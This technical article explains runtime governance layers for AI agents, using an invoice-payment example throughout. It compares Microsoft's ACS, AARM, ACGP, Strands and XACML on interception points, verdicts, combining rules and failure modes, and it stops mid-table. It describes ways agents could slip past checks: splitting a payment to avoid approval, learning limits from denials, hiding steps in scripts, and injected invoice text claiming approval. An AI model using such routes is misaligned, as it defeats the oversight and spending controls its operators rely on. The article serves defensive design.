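# Runtime governance of AI agents: defining interventions, tripwires and thresholds

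## What a runtime governance layer does

In an AI agent, a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, which are software functions that query a database, send an email or move money. A runtime governance layer is software outside the model that checks the agent's proposed actions before they take effect and can stop, change or delay them. It works while the agent is running, unlike checks made before deployment, such as testing the model, or reading the logs after something has gone wrong.

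Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, gives several reasons for checking at that moment, including that tool calls often have permanent effects and that an agent can make hundreds a minute, more than any person could review as they happen.

### The agent's working cycle

An accounts-payable agent, which reads and pays suppliers' invoices, has paid out $41,000 today and now proposes to pay an invoice for $12,400. Company rules require human approval for any payment above $10,000 and cap total payments at $50,000 a day.

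To make the payment, the host (the program that runs the agent) first calls the model, sending it the instructions, the invoice, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns a request to call the payment tool with the supplier's account number and the amount. No money has moved yet, because the model only produces output, which the host has to act on. Without a governance layer, the host now runs the tool, receives a result such as the bank's confirmation or an error message, adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. The model requests the next step, perhaps marking the invoice as paid, and the cycle continues until it returns a final answer instead of another request.

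The host consults the governance layer at fixed places in this cycle, called interception points. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a draft format for such checks, has eight: at the start and end of a session, on the incoming request and the final output, and before and after each model call and each tool call. The guardrails in Foundry, Microsoft's commercial platform for building agents, check at only four: user input, tool call, tool response and output (Microsoft, *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs*, 2026).

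For the invoice, the most important place to check is between the model's request and the host's execution of it, while the payment is still only proposed. A check there can compare the $12,400 payment with the $10,000 approval limit. It can also add the payment to the $41,000 already paid that day and find that the total would reach $53,400, which is $3,400 over the daily limit. The approval rule sends the payment to a person, but the daily limit forbids it, and the house rules don't say whether that person may lift the daily limit. A check after the tool call would find the same breach, but only after the money had been sent.

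### Who wrote the specifications

Several parties have described runtime governance layers in detail. Most of them sell products or services that their descriptions help promote, and none of the descriptions is an established standard.

Microsoft, which sells cloud services for building and running agents, announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS) on 2 June 2026. ACS is the policy component of Microsoft's free Agent Governance Toolkit. It consists of a file format for declaring which rules apply at which interception point, and software that evaluates them. The version in June was 0.3.1-beta, a public preview that may still change. Different editions share that number. In Microsoft's announcement, a policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate, and redactions are separate effects. The edition inside the toolkit, documented in Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, removes the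 effects and adds a fifth verdict for changed actions. A contract that requires "ACS 0.3.1-beta" should therefore name the edition.

The Agent Control Standard, a separate project coordinated by staff at the security company Zenity, is also abbreviated ACS and has its own three verdicts: allow, deny and modify. Below, ACS means Microsoft's specification.

Herman Errico published version 1.0 of Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) in February 2026. It specifies what a product must do to qualify as AARM, but not how to build it. The paper lists Errico as an independent researcher, while Cloud Security Alliance's *AARM* places him at Vanta, which sells compliance software. Vanta gave the specification to the Alliance, an industry association, on 30 April 2026, as Errico (2026) wrote in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*. He now co-chairs the Alliance's *Autonomous Action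 Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group*, which is still developing the text. The Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane*, a companion paper on fitting AARM into its wider architecture, was open for public comment until 10 July 2026.

The Agentic Cognitive Governance Protocol (ACGP) checks an agent's actions and scores the quality of its recorded reasoning. The specification is an alpha draft, v1.0.0-alpha.2, with a core document dated 12 March 2026. It warns implementers that breaking changes may come before a stable release. MeaningStack probably has a commercial interest in ACGP, as it maintains a software package of the same name that requires a key to a hosted service. It is unclear whether MeaningStack also wrote the specification.

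Strands Agents is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, made by Amazon Web Services, which sells the computing power and model access that agents use. Its "interventions" are a working software feature rather than a proposed industry standard. The toolkit's documentation page, *Interventions*, gives no date or separate version number for the feature.

These projects also run inside one another. An add-on connects Microsoft's toolkit to Strands. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* uses another set of terms for its responses: deny, allow and steer.

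### Deciding and enforcing

To stop a payment, one component must determine that it breaks a rule, and another must keep it from reaching the bank. Security engineers call these components the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. A single program can contain both, as in Strands, where a check returns a decision and the toolkit applies it.

Microsoft's ACS separates evaluating an action from enforcing the verdict. The host assembles a snapshot, a structured record of the proposed action and its circumstances, and passes it to the ACS software. The software evaluates the rules and returns a verdict, which the host has to carry out. The software keeps no memory between calls that could affect a later verdict, so the snapshot must contain everything it needs.

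Suppose the host sends the invoice amount of $12,400 but leaves out the $41,000 already paid that day. The ACS software can then apply the approval rule but cannot detect a breach of the daily limit. It returns "escalate", a manager who sees a genuine invoice approves it, and the day's payments reach $53,400. The decision was correct on the facts supplied, and the host enforced it, but the snapshot was incomplete. An auditor who examined only the rules would miss this fault.

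A governance layer may also enforce nothing. MeaningStack's *ACGP* describes a package that puts records of the agent's work in a background queue and sends them every five seconds by default, while the agent continues without waiting. This is useful for monitoring, but it cannot hold a payment, which can clear before its evaluation comes back. Anyone comparing products should find out which component can hold a request before it reaches the bank.

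Errico's paper and ACS differ more fundamentally on which components to trust with enforcement. Errico treats the whole orchestration layer, meaning the model, its prompts, its memory and the code that directs them, as potentially compromised because it processes text from outside. ACS relies on the host to report the situation accurately and carry out the verdict, and the host often contains much of that same layer. This difference matters less where the host is conventional code that hostile text cannot rewrite, but it becomes serious where the agent can edit files or run programs on the host machine. Errico's paper proposes four places to put enforcement, which vary in how hard they are to bypass. They include a gateway on the network route to the tools and monitoring in the operating system's kernel.

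### Why prompts and access control are not enough

Microsoft holds that writing the house rules into the agent's instructions, such as "never pay more than $10,000 without approval", is useful but enforces nothing, although it is the easiest way to impose them. It explains that the model receives instructions in the same stream as user input, retrieved documents and tool results, some of which an attacker may have written. If the $12,400 invoice contains a line stating that the finance director has already approved it, the model has to weigh that line against the company's rule, and nothing compels it to follow the rule. Instructions can also fail without an attacker, because a model that loses track of the day's payments will exceed the daily limit even if the limit is still in its instructions.

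The argument is based on how models receive text, so it does not depend on a failure rate, and Microsoft does not give one. A well-instructed model may follow the rule nearly every time. But a company that forbids payments above a limit usually wants to make them impossible, and a prompt only makes them less likely.

Access control is a real barrier because it operates outside the model, but it checks only whether a credential may use a resource. The agent's credential may use the payment service because the agent's job is to pay invoices. Microsoft gives the example of a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service. The token is harmless when the agent posts a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Errico makes the same point with an agent that may read customer records and may send email. Policy allows each action, but reading the records and then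 emailing them to an outsider is a data breach.

This criticism applies only partly to the invoice example. A payment service can keep a running total and refuse any payment that would take the day's spending above $50,000. The service is probably the better place to enforce a simple spending cap, because the refusal holds even if the agent's host is faulty. But the service has no access to the path, the sequence of steps the agent has already taken in the current task. It therefore cannot check whether the supplier's account number came from the company's register or from an email the agent opened ten minutes earlier. A rule that depends on that difference needs a check with access to the path.

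Access control is also becoming less static. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks*, Microsoft described controls on 19 October 2026 that let a company tighten an agent's access during a task, for instance by withdrawing its permission to change data while still letting it read that data. Agents still need narrow permissions under a governance layer. Errico warns that even perfect checks in context fail if the agent acts under an identity that is too powerful.

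Software for evaluating rules existed before AI agents did. Open Policy Agent and Cedar are general policy engines that check structured data against rules and return the same result for the same input, such as whether a given role may approve a given sum. Microsoft points out that they have no model of an agent's cycle, so they do not determine when to check a rule, which facts to collect first, or what the host should do with the result. ACS can use either engine to evaluate the rules and supplies these missing functions.

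### What "denied" leaves out

Suppose three companies run the same accounts-payable agent under different governance layers, and each layer stops the $12,400 payment and logs it as "denied".

At one company, the layer works like the "deny" action in Strands. The host cancels the call and the model receives the reason, then "adjusts its approach", in the words of Strands Agents. If the reason is that payments above $10,000 need approval, the agent might instead propose splitting the invoice into two payments of $6,200, neither of which needs approval. The first would go through and bring the day's total to $47,200. The second would bring it to $53,400, and only a working check on the daily total would stop it.

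Another company's layer behaves like the "guide" action, also from Strands. It too cancels the call, but it returns advice for the model to follow when it retries, such as requesting approval and scheduling the payment for tomorrow. A second attempt is the intended result here, so an auditor who finds one should not read it as evasion.

The last company's layer stops the agent completely, which ACGP's *Glossary* calls "halt". The supplier and every other supplier whose invoice was waiting in the session go unpaid until somebody restarts the agent.

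ACS also leaves it unclear whether an agent may try again after a "deny". Microsoft requires the host to block the action but leaves the host to run the cycle, so two hosts can both obey the verdict and still differ on retries. Under ACGP's *Core Concepts & Terminology*, responses are only advisory unless the operator switches on active mode, so by default the record can show "block" for a payment that the bank has already made.

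Much of the confusion about runtime governance comes from using one word for both verdicts and interventions. A verdict is what an evaluation concludes about a proposed action, including that it could not reach a conclusion. An intervention is what is then done to the action, the session or the agent. For example, the finding "this payment would exceed the daily limit" can support a verdict of deny. Cancelling the call, returning advice and ending the session are interventions. The specifications use the term "intervention" differently. ACGP defines it as the decision itself, and Microsoft's "intervention points" are places where a check occurs, whatever its result.

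A rule can trigger a response through a tripwire or a threshold. A tripwire is a yes-or-no condition that triggers a fixed response whenever it is met, regardless of any score. The house rule against paying more than $50,000 a day is an example. A threshold is a value on a scale at which the response changes. Under the $10,000 approval limit, for example, the agent may make payments up to that amount by itself if the daily limit allows, but a person has to decide on larger ones.

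## Specifying the action, the moment and the context to be judged

A specification has to state when the governance layer evaluates an action, what counts as one action and what information the evaluation receives. Otherwise, two layers can both enforce the $10,000 approval limit and still treat the same invoice differently. They may differ in whether they check a payment before or after it reaches the bank, and in whether they treat each tool call as a separate payment or add up everything the agent has paid on the invoice.

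### Interception points

A company that uses ACS declares its rules in a manifest file, which assigns a policy to each interception point the company wants to check. The table applies Microsoft's descriptions of the eight points to the invoice.

| Interception point | What ACS evaluates | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Configuration, before the session begins | The bank account the agent will pay from |
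| `input` | The incoming request, before the model receives it | "Pay this week's invoices" |
| `pre_model_call` | The full context on its way to the model | The invoice text, with any instructions hidden in it |
| `post_model_call` | The model's response, before the host acts on it | The request to pay $12,400 |
| `pre_tool_call` | One tool call, before it runs | The payment tool, the account number and the amount |
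| `post_tool_call` | One tool result, before it returns to the agent | The bank's confirmation |
| `output` | The final response | The message that the invoice is paid |
| `agent_shutdown` | End-of-session details | A summary of payments for the log |

Both `post_model_call` and `pre_tool_call` come before any money moves, but they differ in how much a rule can examine. If a model requests two $6,200 payments as separate tool calls in one response, a rule at `post_model_call` can examine both. A rule at `pre_tool_call` evaluates one call at a time and can take the other into account only if the host includes it in the snapshot.

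A denial at `post_tool_call` can only keep the bank's confirmation from the agent, which may then request the same payment again.

Strands Agents allows interventions at five points, which it calls lifecycle methods, and restricts which interventions can be used at each. Besides "deny" and "guide", it offers "proceed", which lets the step continue; "confirm", which pauses for human approval; and "transform", which changes the content.

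| Strands method | Closest ACS point | Interventions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| `before_invocation` | `input` | Proceed, deny, guide, transform |
| `before_model_call` | `pre_model_call` | Proceed, deny, guide, transform |
| `after_model_call` | `post_model_call` | Proceed, guide, transform |
| `before_tool_call` | `pre_tool_call` | Proceed, deny, guide, confirm, transform |
| `after_tool_call` | `post_tool_call` | Proceed, transform |

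The approval limit has to go in `before_tool_call`, because "confirm" works nowhere else. Returning "deny" after a tool call only produces a warning. These differences matter when a company moves rules between systems. For example, an ACS policy that denies a payment request at `post_model_call` has no direct equivalent in Strands, so the developer must move it to `before_tool_call`, where it no longer evaluates the whole response.

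A deployment may also use fewer points than its specification lists. According to Strands Agents, the add-on that connects Microsoft's toolkit to Strands checks tool calls before they run. An auditor should ask which points the host actually calls.

None of the ACS or Strands points falls during a tool call. That hardly matters for a payment, but some actions continue for minutes and can go wrong along the way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared several governance methods in simulations of agents that control robots. Checks before an action worked equally well in all of them. Only the paper's own system kept checking during the action, so the others detected none of the violations that arose then. It detected 61.3%, which means that even a dedicated monitor missed more than a third.

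### What counts as one action

ACS evaluates a single tool call at `pre_tool_call`. OWASP, a software security non-profit, has published a similar check that runs after the host extracts the tool's inputs and before it calls the tool. OWASP's message format also includes identifiers for the session, turn and step, which help an auditor trace a payment to the request that led to it.

If a payment tool accepts a list, one tool call can pay thirty invoices, so the approval rule has to examine every entry. Checking each payment is harder when the agent can write code. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that a governance layer may treat a whole script as one step, which hides any violation inside it. An agent could write a script that pays suppliers through the bank's own interface, and the layer would have only the command "run this script"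 to evaluate. The paper suggests running such code in an isolated environment that exposes each request to the operating system as a separate step, but it describes connecting that environment to a governance layer as an open engineering problem.

Kaptein and Khan list an affiliation with Kyvvu, a company that makes a governance platform. Their paper leaves the size of a step to the implementer but distinguishes three types. A stochastic step is a call to a language model, whose output can vary. A deterministic step is a call to a tool with a fixed format, such as a database query. A composite step hands work to another agent, which then produces its own path.

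Rules that count payments can miss those made within composite steps. If the accounts-payable agent asks a second agent to pay the invoice, the first agent's path contains a delegation but no payment. Kaptein and colleagues say that what the second agent should report back is an unsolved question. They suggest that it report at least the highest sensitivity of the data it used and any restrictions on that data. This minimum doesn't include how much money the second agent spent, so a company with payment limits would have to add the amounts to the report.

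### The ACS policy input

For each evaluation, ACS builds a structured record called the policy input from the snapshot and the manifest. Before the $12,400 payment, it would contain these fields:

- `intervention_point`, which is `pre_tool_call`.
- `policy_target`, the value under evaluation. Here it is the payment tool's arguments, meaning the account number and the amount.
- `snapshot`, the wider context from the host, such as the agent's role, its earlier tool calls and any approvals.
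- `annotations`, the findings of other software that runs before the policy, such as a classifier that estimates whether the invoice is fraudulent.
- `tool`, the tool's name, its clearance and its security labels.

The labels allow rules about where data comes from and where it may go. The host tracks the data's origin and puts source labels in the snapshot, while the manifest describes what each tool may receive. Suppose the host labels each account number "register" or "email" according to where the agent found it, and the payment tool may receive only numbers from the register. A rule can then refuse a payment to an account number found in an email, however small the amount. But ACS takes the labels from the host, so if the host wrongly labels a number from an email as "register", the rule allows the payment.

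The same dependence applies to everything else in the snapshot, since ACS keeps no memory between calls. The rules can still use history if the host collects it. agentgateway (2026), an open-source project for routing agents' traffic, notes that a company can feed a record of earlier calls into a policy engine that has no memory. Microsoft also lets an ACS verdict include labels, which the host can store with the data and add to later snapshots.

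Missing facts do not always cause an error. ACS fails closed, meaning that it returns "deny" when the evaluation itself breaks down. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, for example, a manifest that points to a tool name missing from the snapshot produces a denial. But the tutorial's policy has a default verdict of "allow" and is written in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, in which a condition that refers to a missing field does not match. If a company wrote a rule on earlier payments in the same style and the host left those payments out, the policy would return "allow" without an error. A safer policy would deny the new payment whenever the field for earlier payments is absent.

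Strands Agents lets a check keep its own state between calls. In one example, a rate limiter counts tool calls and refuses the eleventh. This is easier to write than a complete snapshot, but the same call can get a different verdict depending on how many came before it. The example's count also returns to zero whenever the program creates a new limiter. ACS is easier to audit because it returns the same verdict for the same manifest, snapshot, settings and annotations, so an auditor who has all of them can repeat the evaluation.

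### Rules on single actions and rules on paths

A rule on a single action uses only the proposed step, whereas a rule on a path also uses the steps before it. Kaptein and colleagues set out a formal model of this difference in March 2026. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. It defines each policy as a function:

`π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]`

- `π_j` is one of the company's policies, and `j` identifies which one.
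- `A` is the agent's identity, together with registered facts such as its purpose and risk class.
- `P_i` is the path so far, from step `s_1` to step `s_i`. Each step consists of its type `τ`, its input `d_in` and its output `d_out`.
- `s*` is the proposed step. It has a type and an input but no output yet, because it has not run.
- `Σ` is the state that all the company's agents share, such as which agents have opened which kinds of data.
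- `[0, 1]` is the range of the result, which is the probability that carrying out `s*` would violate policy `j`.

Access control is a special case of a policy that uses only `A` and the type of the proposed step. It returns 0 if the agent may take that type of step and 1 if not. A prompt does not count as a policy because it evaluates nothing. Kaptein and colleagues also require every policy to return the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can recompute the result.

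Their main example, much like Errico's, is an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Access control returns 0 for both steps. Their policy against data leaks gives every tool step a sensitivity label between 0 and a fixed ceiling. When a step finishes, the governance layer writes the step's label into `Σ`. If the agent then proposes to send data outside, the policy returns the highest label so far divided by the ceiling, and for any other proposal it returns 0.

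Suppose the ceiling is 10 and customer records have a label of 7. The agent first proposes to read the records. The read scores 0 because it sends nothing outside, so it goes ahead, and `Σ` now contains a 7. When the agent then proposes the external email, the email scores 7/10, or 0.7, though it would have scored 0 before the read. The company must decide what response a score of 0.7 triggers.

The policy catches the sequence but ignores the email's content. After the read, every external email in that task scores 0.7, even one that only confirms a delivery date, because the highest label never falls. The 0.7 is also doubtful as a probability, since it is a ratio of two labels that somebody chose. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that such scores need calibration against records of real violations, and that too few of those records exist yet.

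Five of the paper's eight example policies use the path. The other three depend only on `A`, so the layer can run them once before the task starts. One of them, a limit on operating hours, seems misplaced. An agent that starts just before closing time would pass the check and could continue working all night. The check's result also depends on the current time, which is not among the model's four inputs, so an auditor could not recompute it from those inputs.

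### One invoice, two payments

Suppose the agent submits the $12,400 invoice as two payments of $6,200. The result depends on which amount the approval rule compares with $10,000.

| Amount compared with $10,000 | First payment | Second payment |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed payment | $6,200: passes | $6,200: passes |
| All payments on this invoice in the path, plus the proposed one | $6,200: passes | $12,400: needs approval |
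| The full invoice amount, which the agent read earlier in the path | $12,400: needs approval | $12,400: needs approval |

A rule that checks each payment separately misses an invoice split into smaller payments. Adding up the payments on the invoice catches the split, but only after half the money has gone. Checking the full invoice amount against the limit catches it at the first payment.

Both path rules need to match payments to invoices, but a payment tool that takes only an account number and an amount does not show which invoice a payment is for. The company could total payments by supplier instead, though it would then send two genuine $6,200 invoices from the same supplier for approval. The path also ends with the task, so if the agent pays the second half tomorrow in a new task, the running total starts from zero unless the host fetches the earlier payment from the accounts or the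 layer keeps it in `Σ`.

The wording of a path rule also matters. One of the paper's policies blocks an external action by a high-risk agent if the path contains no human approval. Taken literally, this policy would allow one approval early in the task to cover every later payment.

Kaptein and colleagues assume that current agents do not plan their steps to stay under a layer's limits, partly because they keep no model of themselves from one task to the next. This assumption is less safe within a single task, where an agent can learn the limit from one denial and use it in its next request.

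Checking a path rule does not require rereading the whole path at every step. Kaptein and colleagues propose keeping a few running values for each task, such as the number of steps and whether a person has given approval. *MI9*, a framework developed at the bank Barclays (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), uses finite-state machines, which track only how far a sequence has progressed. In their example, a bank transfer moves the machine from "idle" to "pending approval". If a manager approves within 60 seconds, the machine accepts the sequence. Otherwise, it may report a violation. The host must hold the transfer during that time, or the money will leave before the machine reaches a result.

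Each machine follows only one agent, so if two agents each paid half of the invoice, neither machine would record more than $6,200. Wang and colleagues also claim that late messages can make a machine miss a violation but never report a false one. This is hard to reconcile with their example, where a manager's approval that reached the machine after 60 seconds would have the same effect as no approval.

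### What more context costs

Extra context takes time to evaluate. Kaptein and colleagues expect, but have not measured, that evaluation time at each step will grow in proportion to the number of policies and stay short compared with a language model's response time. This is plausible for simple comparisons, but a check that uses a second language model to decide whether a payment matches its invoice adds the time of another model call. Microsoft's ACS can report how long its policies and annotations take, so a company can measure the delay on its own agents.

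A snapshot that includes the agent's earlier tool calls also creates a privacy risk, because it may contain bank details and private emails, and an outside service that produces annotations may receive some of them. The stored records then hold the same sensitive data that the rules protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping scores and decisions widely available to auditors while restricting access to the content of each step. By default, ACS leaves tool arguments and personal data out of its logs. This protects suppliers and staff, but an auditor cannot repeat an evaluation from those logs alone.

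Shared state is harder to manage because several agents read and change it at once. Kyvvu's platform uses eventual consistency, in which copies of the state may differ briefly before they match. Kaptein and colleagues concede that this approach may miss violations when many agents run together. For example, two agents could each propose paying half of the $12,400 invoice at the same moment. Both evaluations would use a state that shows no earlier payment on the invoice, so both payments would pass.

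Strict consistency, which gives every evaluation the latest state, would not be enough to prevent this. In the paper's design, `Σ` changes only when a step finishes, so the first payment would not appear in `Σ` until the bank had processed it. The layer would also have to reserve the first $6,200 as soon as it allowed the payment, and release it if the bank refused the payment.

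## Specifying the possible verdicts, including errors and conflicts

A governance layer needs more verdicts than "yes" and "no". Suppose it checks the $12,400 payment against the daily limit but cannot reach the database that holds the day's total. A "yes" could let the payment exceed the limit, while a "no" would stop it but leave an auditor unable to tell from the record whether the payment was over the limit or the database had failed.

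A specification has to list every result an evaluation can return, including failure. It also needs a rule for combining several verdicts on the same action into one.

### Permit, deny, not applicable and indeterminate

XACML 3.0, an access-control standard from the industry body OASIS, has four decisions. Each XACML rule has a fixed effect, either permit or deny, and returns it only when the rule's conditions hold. For the invoice, the four decisions could arise like this:

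- **Permit:** A rule permits payments to suppliers on the company's register, and this supplier is on it.
- **Deny:** A rule denies payments that take the day's total above $50,000, and this one would take it to $53,400.
- **Not applicable:** A rule denies payments to suppliers under investigation, and this supplier is not under investigation.
- **Indeterminate:** The daily-limit rule needs the day's total, and the database does not answer.

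A newer OASIS draft, ACAL, keeps the same four.

"Not applicable" is different from "permit", because if no rule matches, no rule has permitted the payment. Cedar returns "deny" when no rule permits the request, but if no rule matches, Open Policy Agent returns an undefined result, meaning no value, unless the policy's author has set a default. A host that blocks only on "deny" would let the undefined result through, so a company that moves its rules from Cedar to Open Policy Agent should add a default of "deny".

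XACML has a similar gap at the enforcement point. OASIS defines a deny-biased version, which lets an action through only on "permit", and a permit-biased version, which blocks only on "deny". The base version leaves the behaviour on "not applicable" and "indeterminate" undefined. Two products that conform to XACML could therefore both receive "indeterminate" for the invoice, and one would pay it while the other would not. A contract should specify whether enforcement is deny-biased or permit-biased.

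A missing fact can produce either of these decisions, depending on the `MustBePresent` setting. When the setting is on, the result is "indeterminate", and the response can name the missing fact so that the enforcement point can supply it and resend the request. When the setting is off, a rule that uses the fact to determine whether it applies does not match, as happens with a missing field in Rego.

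XACML has no decision that means "ask a person". A rule can instead attach an obligation to its decision, such as "permit, after a manager approves", and the enforcement point may let the action through only if it understands the obligation and can carry it out. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design. All of its authors work for SuperAgentX AI, which sells agent software. ACS and ACGP make "escalate" a separate decision, which is harder for a host to overlook. Obligations are more flexible, since one "permit" can require both an approval and a redaction.

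Obligations can also weaken a denial. XACML's base enforcement point denies access "only if" it can carry out the obligations attached to the denial. Read literally, this means it need not block a payment if it cannot send a required alert to the finance team. The deny-biased version would still block the payment.

### Rules that are not broken yet

A rule about an agent's path may have no final verdict while the path is unfinished. For example, under the rule "do not pay this invoice until a manager has approved it", the agent has neither satisfied nor broken the rule until the manager approves or the agent pays. Approval satisfies the rule, and payment without approval breaks it permanently.

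Runtime verification, the study of checking programs as they run, has formal verdicts for this situation. *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, uses three: true, false and inconclusive. LTL stands for linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. The verdict is true if every possible continuation of the path satisfies the rule, false if every continuation breaks it, and inconclusive otherwise.

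For some rules, the verdict is always "inconclusive". An agent can never conclusively break the rule "pay every valid invoice eventually", because it might still pay tomorrow, or conclusively satisfy it, because another invoice might arrive. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart therefore split the inconclusive verdict into a possible violation, when an invoice is outstanding, and possible conformity, when none is. A deadline is probably more useful to an accounts department, because "pay within 30 days" sets a definite date on which the agent breaks the rule if it hasn't paid.

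A specification should give "inconclusive" and XACML's "indeterminate" separate names because they require different responses. An indeterminate result means that the evaluation failed, whereas an inconclusive one means that it worked but the agent could still either comply with the rule or break it. A layer will usually have to block a payment when the check on the daily limit returns an error. But it has to let the agent continue when a rule is merely inconclusive, or the agent could never take its first step.

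### Acting on predicted violations

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) applies the three-valued verdicts to AI agents. Its example rules include a daily limit and human authorisation for transactions above $10,000.

The TRAC system separates recognising events from reasoning about their order. A labeller, which may be ordinary code or a language model, turns each step into true-or-false statements such as "manager approved" or "invoice paid". After every step, a monitor rewrites the rule so that it contains only what the rest of the path must satisfy. The rule "do not pay until approved" stays unchanged until either event happens, then becomes "true" on approval or "false" on payment without approval.

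The logic doesn't do arithmetic, so the labeller has to add up the day's payments and supply the statement "this payment exceeds the daily limit". Alamdari and colleagues prove that the monitor's final verdicts are correct as long as the labeller makes no mistakes. If a language model labels an invoice "approved" because the invoice includes a line to that effect, the monitor will reach a wrong verdict even though it applies the logic correctly.

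A second version of TRAC predicts violations. It samples several possible continuations from the agent's model, each a fixed number of steps long, and checks the rule on every one:

`predicted risk = continuations that break the rule ÷ continuations sampled`

If 6 of 20 continuations break the rule, the predicted risk is 0.3. When the risk reaches the operator's threshold, the monitor intervenes before any violation has occurred. It can draw a new output from the model, add a reminder of the rule to the prompt, or take the next output from a safer model. These mild responses suit a prediction, since the agent may not have proposed anything forbidden yet.

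With twenty continuations of three steps each, the method requires 60 extra model outputs before the agent takes one real step. The continuations also contain empty inputs in place of later tool results, so they cannot reflect an email that gives the agent a new account number for the supplier.

Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC in three simulated environments: package delivery, cooking and science experiments. They report that prediction and intervention significantly reduced violations while largely preserving task performance. They also found that when small models supplied the labels, the monitor detected violations at least as well as leading models that judged the logs directly. This supports dividing the work between a labeller and a monitor, but the correct answers in the detection test came from the same monitor with perfect labels. The test therefore cannot show whether a formula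 captures what a rule was intended to mean, and a mismatch between the two is a likely source of error when a company translates its own policies.

Once the agent has broken a rule, the basic monitor also keeps returning "violated" for the rest of the path. A variant resets the rule after each violation. An accounts department would need this variant, because otherwise the first violation would hide all the later ones.

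### When rules disagree

Four combining rules cover most systems:

- **Deny-overrides:** One "deny" outweighs any number of permits.
- **Permit-overrides:** One "permit" outweighs any number of denials.
- **First-applicable:** The layer goes through the rules in a fixed order and takes the first "permit" or "deny".
- **Strictest-wins:** The layer ranks all possible results and takes the most severe. The ranking in ACGP's *Blueprints, Traces & Evaluation* (2026) is halt, block, escalate, nudge, ok.

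For the $12,400 invoice, the approval rule returns "escalate" and the daily limit returns "block". Under strictest-wins the result is "block", so no manager receives a request. The house rules left open whether a manager may lift the daily limit, but this combining rule rules it out. A company that wants managers to be able to lift the limit must make it return "escalate" instead.

Errors are harder to combine. Suppose XACML evaluates three rules for a payment. The supplier-register rule returns "permit", the rule on suppliers under investigation returns "not applicable" and the third rule fails. XACML keeps track of what the failed rule could have returned. The daily-limit rule could only have denied the payment, while a rule that permits payments matching a purchase order could only have permitted it.

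| XACML combining rule | Failed rule could only deny | Failed rule could only permit |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Indeterminate | Permit |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable, register rule first | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable, failed rule first | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit |
| Permit-unless-deny | Permit | Permit |

Deny-overrides is the only combining method here whose result depends on what the failed rule could have returned. It returns "permit" if the purchase-order rule failed, because that rule could at most have added a second permit, which would have changed nothing. It returns "indeterminate" if the daily-limit rule failed, because that rule could have denied the payment. In that case, a deny-biased enforcement point blocks the payment and a permit-biased one allows it.

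The rules in the last two rows can let an action through when a check has not been completed. OASIS recommends both for the top level of a policy because they always return a definite "permit" or "deny". Despite its cautious name, deny-unless-permit needs only one permit, so the payment goes through even though nobody has checked the daily total. Permit-unless-deny treats every error as permission.

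Combining rules with the same name may also behave differently. XACML 3.0 still includes an older version of deny-overrides for combining whole policies, and this version treats any indeterminate policy as "deny". If the permit, the not-applicable result and the error came from three separate policies, the older version would deny the payment in both columns of the table. A specification should therefore give the rule's full identifier, which contains the version number.

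Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, who wrote a formal definition of XACML 3.0, argue that defining a standard in English paragraphs leads to misinterpretation. OASIS makes short pseudocode authoritative for XACML's combining rules and treats the English descriptions as explanation only. Newer specifications could do the same with little effort.

ACGP illustrates the need, because its strictest-wins rule does not apply across all its checks. If any tripwire fires, ACGP returns the strictest tripwire result without running the ordinary rule checks or considering the agent's quality score. Suppose a tripwire returns "nudge" for any payment to a new supplier, and an ordinary check returns "block" for any payment above the daily limit. If a $12,400 payment to a new supplier exceeds that limit, it gets a "nudge", although the ordinary check would have blocked it. Hard limits in ACGP should therefore be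 set as tripwires.

In Microsoft's example of an ACS manifest, one policy evaluates each tool call. A company that puts several rules into such a policy also has to include the rule for combining them.

### When a rule edits the action

The order in which rules run affects the verdict whenever one rule can change the action that later rules evaluate. Suppose the accounts-payable agent tries to email an outside accountant a payment summary that contains a freelancer's social security number. In Strands, the company has one check that replaces social security numbers with "[REDACTED]" and another that denies any email containing one.

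| Order of checks | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Redact, then deny | The second check finds no number | The email goes out without the number |
| Deny, then redact | The first check finds the number, and the second never runs | The agent cannot send the email |

Both results protect the freelancer, but the accountant receives the summary in only one of them. Redacting first also means the second check can show whether the redaction worked. For example, the redactor in Strands Agents' documentation looks for digits separated by hyphens, so it would miss a number written without them. A broader second check could still stop the email.

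Approval raises the same problem. If a manager approves the $12,400 payment and a later check changes the account number, the company pays an account that the manager never saw. Any check that edits an action should run before the request for approval.

Strands runs checks in the order the developer registers them. Its verdicts, from highest to lowest precedence, are deny, confirm, guide, transform and proceed. If a check returns "deny", Strands skips the remaining checks. It keeps running them after a "guide", so the model receives the combined advice of every check that returned that verdict.

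Short-circuiting saves time because a quick permission check can make a slow evaluation by a language model unnecessary. It also leaves gaps in the record. If the approval check denies a payment first, the log will not show that the payment would also have broken the daily limit. A check that counts attempts will miss those that an earlier check denied. In XACML, a deny-overrides evaluation may process rules in any order and stops at the first "deny", so the obligations attached to the denial can vary even though the decision does not. OASIS offers an ordered version for systems that cannot tolerate this variation.

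Without a rule for combining verdicts, the result can depend on which check happens to act last. Strands Agents warns that its older plugins, which edit an event directly, can conflict silently, and that the last edit overrides earlier ones.

### When the evaluation fails

The opposite of failing closed is failing open, which means allowing the action when the evaluation breaks down. In Strands, the developer chooses for each check:

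| Setting | If the daily-limit check throws an error |
|---|---|
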